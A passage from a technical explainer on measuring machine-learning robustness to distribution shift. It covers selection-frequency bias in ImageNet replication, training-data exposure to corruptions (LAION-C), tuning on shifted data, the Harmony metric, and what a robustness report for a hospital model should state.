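| Same distribution as the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point range is about as wide as the range among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. Oddly, though, the matched set was much harder even though the original images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71.

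Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the selection frequencies, which were estimated from only about ten workers per image. Suppose 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 50% would pick an unclear one. Clear images make up 90% of the original test set but only 30% of the new pool, because ImageNet's makers had already removed most unclear ones. If 8 out of 10 workers picked an image, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that it is clear if it came from the original test set, but only 65% if it came from the new pool. In a larger group of workers, an average of 89% would pick the original image and 76% the new one, even though 8 out of 10 workers had picked each.

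In Engstrom and colleagues' simple model of this process, the finished set is a mixture of two distributions of selection frequencies, the intended one and the pool's. With $n$ workers per image, the intended distribution makes up a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the set, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the pool's distribution. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the pool's distribution makes up 29% of the set with ten workers per image and 9% with forty.

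Engstrom and colleagues then collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the two sets did not match. After they reweighted the new images to have the original selection frequencies and corrected for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the exact figure depends on the statistical model, but all three corrections explain at least half of the drop. When they repeated the matching on the original ratings with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

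The models did make more errors on the new images, but about 8 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy come from images that people also find less clear. Only the remaining points can count as evidence that models fail on new photographs of the same difficulty. Correcting for the difference in clarity also lowers the slope between old and new accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so newer models no longer have a clear advantage on the new set. A slope near 1 still gives no sign that they overfitted the old set.

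Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one label. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points from the old images to the new ones with that score. When any valid label counted, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1 point. They found several valid labels for 48% of the new images and 16% of the old ones. But those percentages come from two different relabeling projects. An earlier project that relabeled 1,000 images from each set found 34% and 30%, a much smaller difference. If the people who relabeled the new images accepted more labels as valid, counting any valid label would favor those images and understate the drop. The effects of the two explanations also can't simply be added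 together, because workers may well pick an image less often when it shows several things.

Matching cases on a noisy measurement can bias a robustness figure. Suppose a new hospital has sicker patients, and a tester picks those whose noisy severity scores match the old patients' scores. The selected patients will on average be sicker than they look, so the model may seem to fail because of the new hospital when the real cause is more severe illness. Testers should therefore select cases with one set of measurements and check the match with another.

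### Corruptions that models have already seen

ImageNet-C tested robustness to unfamiliar images because the models of the time had learned from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many recent models learn from hundreds of millions of web images or more. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore mean that a model can handle new corruptions, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

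LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Each distortion comes in five levels of severity, and the model chooses among 16 broad classes. The table shows the accuracy of one large vision transformer before and after training on images with these same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
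|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, but it also gives an idea of how much familiarity with the distortions can raise accuracy. Average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly. Someone who saw only the 88% would greatly overestimate how well the model handles distortions it was not trained on.

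The low scores on LAION-C do not prove that models score well on ImageNet-C because they saw similar corruptions in training. LAION-C is also harder, because Li and colleagues set its strongest distortions so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, which would be surprising if web-trained models had only memorized familiar corruptions.

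Retraining a model without the suspect images is a more direct test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) did this for renditions (drawings, paintings and other non-photographic images). CLIP models trained only on natural photographs had about the same effective robustness on natural images as models trained on an unfiltered web collection, but much lower effective robustness on renditions. Including renditions in the training data nearly doubled performance on them. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to a change of style therefore came from training on images in that style.

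If a model trained on the same corruptions used to test it, its score may not predict how well it handles new ones. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model that works on foggy photographs. To predict performance on something new, a tester should search the training data for the test's corruptions, or use corruptions invented after the model was trained. The second option stops working once developers start training on the new test. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the tester should report the score only as "accuracy on fog" and make no claim about unfamiliar conditions. Ordinary boosted trees are easier to check for this problem because they learn only from the table their developer gives them.

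### Tuning on the shifted data

Exposure can also happen during development, if someone uses labeled cases from the new setting to choose a model's configuration and then reports accuracy on the same cases. The reported accuracy will tend to be too high, partly because the chosen configuration was lucky on those cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations that are all truly 75% accurate at a new hospital, and tests each on the same 500 patients. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the best of the 20 would appear about 78.6% accurate if their errors were independent. The excess is smaller in practice because the configurations tend to fail on the same patients. With 50,000 patients, the excess would be at most about 0.4 points.

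The other part of the advantage remains even with a bigger test set. For the ResNet-50 networks described earlier, accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. The best of 20 should therefore be about 4.5 points more accurate on those images than the average one, and would stay ahead on new pixelated images. But a developer without labeled pixelated images could not have identified that network from its ordinary test accuracy. If one research team uses such images to pick its network and a rival uses only ordinary validation data, the 4.5 points reflect access to labels rather than a better training method.

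A domain generalization method tuned on out-of-distribution data can look better than ordinary training only because it had that extra information. TableShift avoided this problem by tuning only on in-distribution data, but the TabPFN-3.5 results with group identifiers probably have it.

Repeated use of a test set does more harm when the set is small. Recht and colleagues found no diminishing returns after almost a decade of competition on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, although they could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, *Beyond IID* found that five repeated rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which average out more of the luck in each split, consistently led to better test results than one round of eight-fold cross-validation.

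A fair procedure for ten hospitals is to set one aside for testing, tune the model by leaving out each of the other nine in turn, and repeat this with each hospital as the test hospital. With 25 configurations, this takes 2,250 training runs. In the 2022 comparison of worst-group accuracy, XGBoost took 7 seconds to train on the largest dataset, and one of the specially trained networks took 26 minutes. At those speeds, the full procedure would take about four and a half hours for XGBoost and more than 40 days on one GPU for the network. For slow models, it is more realistic to reserve two or three hospitals for tuning and others for testing, and to accept a less precise result.

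A robustness figure can also mislead if researchers choose the analysis after seeing the results. Guo fixed the selection rules, predictions and baselines before reading the outputs of the held-out models, and marked everything added later as a follow-up, so readers can give it less weight.

### Averages that hide failures

Before the extra training, the vision transformer averaged 57% accuracy on LAION-C, but its accuracy on the six distortions ranged from 25% to 88%, so the average is a poor estimate of its accuracy on any one of them. The average also depends on which distortions the benchmark includes. Removing the stickers would raise it to 64%, while removing the checkerboard would lower it to 51%.

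The mix of tests can also determine which model ranks first. In MuViS-C, ModernTCN does better than XGBoost on saturated sensors but worse on constant biases. If the benchmark contained only these two kinds of test, XGBoost would have the lower average relative error when constant biases made up more than about 27% of the tests.

The model that ranks first overall may also be beaten on most individual datasets. In BeyondArena, TabICLv2 came first on 19% of the datasets, more than any other model. Tabular foundation models were significantly better than the other models on half of the datasets and clearly worse on 42 of the 142. Since most of the datasets have random splits, the overall ranking mostly reflects performance on data without a deliberate shift. The grouped datasets are more relevant to someone who wants to know how a model would perform at a new hospital.

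Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose reporting a measure called Harmony beside the average. It is close to 1 when a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark. If part $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the benchmark and the model's accuracy is $a_i$ on that part and $\mu$ overall, the measure is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

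where $k$ is the number of parts. The constant $b$ depends on how much the accuracies typically differ from their median, and is never less than 2 percentage points.

The study calculated Harmony for 36 language models on 19 question sets, none of which tested distribution shift. Removing questions from overrepresented topics left accuracy fairly stable on sets with high Harmony, but often changed it significantly on sets with low Harmony, including PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. Average accuracy on a low-Harmony set therefore partly depends on how many questions each topic has.

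However, Harmony is a poor way to detect a group that a model serves badly. Models E and F both misclassify 10% of patients across five equally large age groups. Model E is 90% accurate in every group and has a Harmony of 1. Model F is 95% accurate in four groups and 70% accurate in the fifth, and has a Harmony of 0.86. If model F got every patient in the fifth group wrong, its Harmony would still be 0.86, because the formula already gives that group almost no weight. Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed Harmony to describe how evenly performance is spread, not how large the differences are. For a hospital, a list of accuracies by age group is simpler and more informative.

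Scores for small groups need confidence intervals, and the lowest of many group scores will be low partly by chance. But omitting the group scores is worse. If there are too many to print, the report can list the worst few with their group sizes and put the rest in a file.

### What a robustness report should state

A reader needs enough detail to work out what besides the shift could have produced the figure. The table gives an example for a hypothetical boosted-tree model that predicts deaths in hospital.

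| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Shift tested | Two hospitals that supplied no training data, in 2025 |
| Selection of cases | All 2,400 adult admissions; no matching and no selection by model errors |
| Label quality | Doctors rechecked 200 random cases and found 3 wrong labels |
| Earlier exposure | No pretraining; no patient appears in both training and test data |
| Tuning | 25 configurations compared on two other hospitals; test hospitals used once |
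| Accuracy before and after | 88.0% for 4,000 held-out patients at the training hospitals, 84.5% at the new ones |
| Precision | Drop of 3.5 points, 95% interval 1.7 to 5.3, for these two hospitals only |
| Variation between training runs | Standard deviation of 0.4 points over ten seeds |
| Results by group | 86% and 83% at the two hospitals; 71% for the 310 patients over 80 |
| Comparison | Logistic regression with the same tuning: 85.1% before, 83.9% after |

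The trees were still slightly more accurate than logistic regression at the new hospitals, though the margin is too small to tell which model is better without a paired test. Reporting only the drops in accuracy, 3.5 points for the trees and 1.2 for logistic regression, would make logistic regression look like the better choice. It would also leave out the most urgent problem, which is performance on patients over 80.

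Researchers who report a corruption test should list every corruption and the strengths they used, and say whether the model was trained on any of them. If they report effective robustness, they should identify the reference models and give the line fitted to them.

The most useful addition is a file that lists the prediction, label and group for every test case. Others can then correct labels, change the weights or remove doubtful cases without retraining the model. Recht and colleagues released their test sets and code, so Engstrom and colleagues could check their explanation against the original workers' ratings. Hospitals usually can't publish patient records, but they can keep such a file for an outside auditor.
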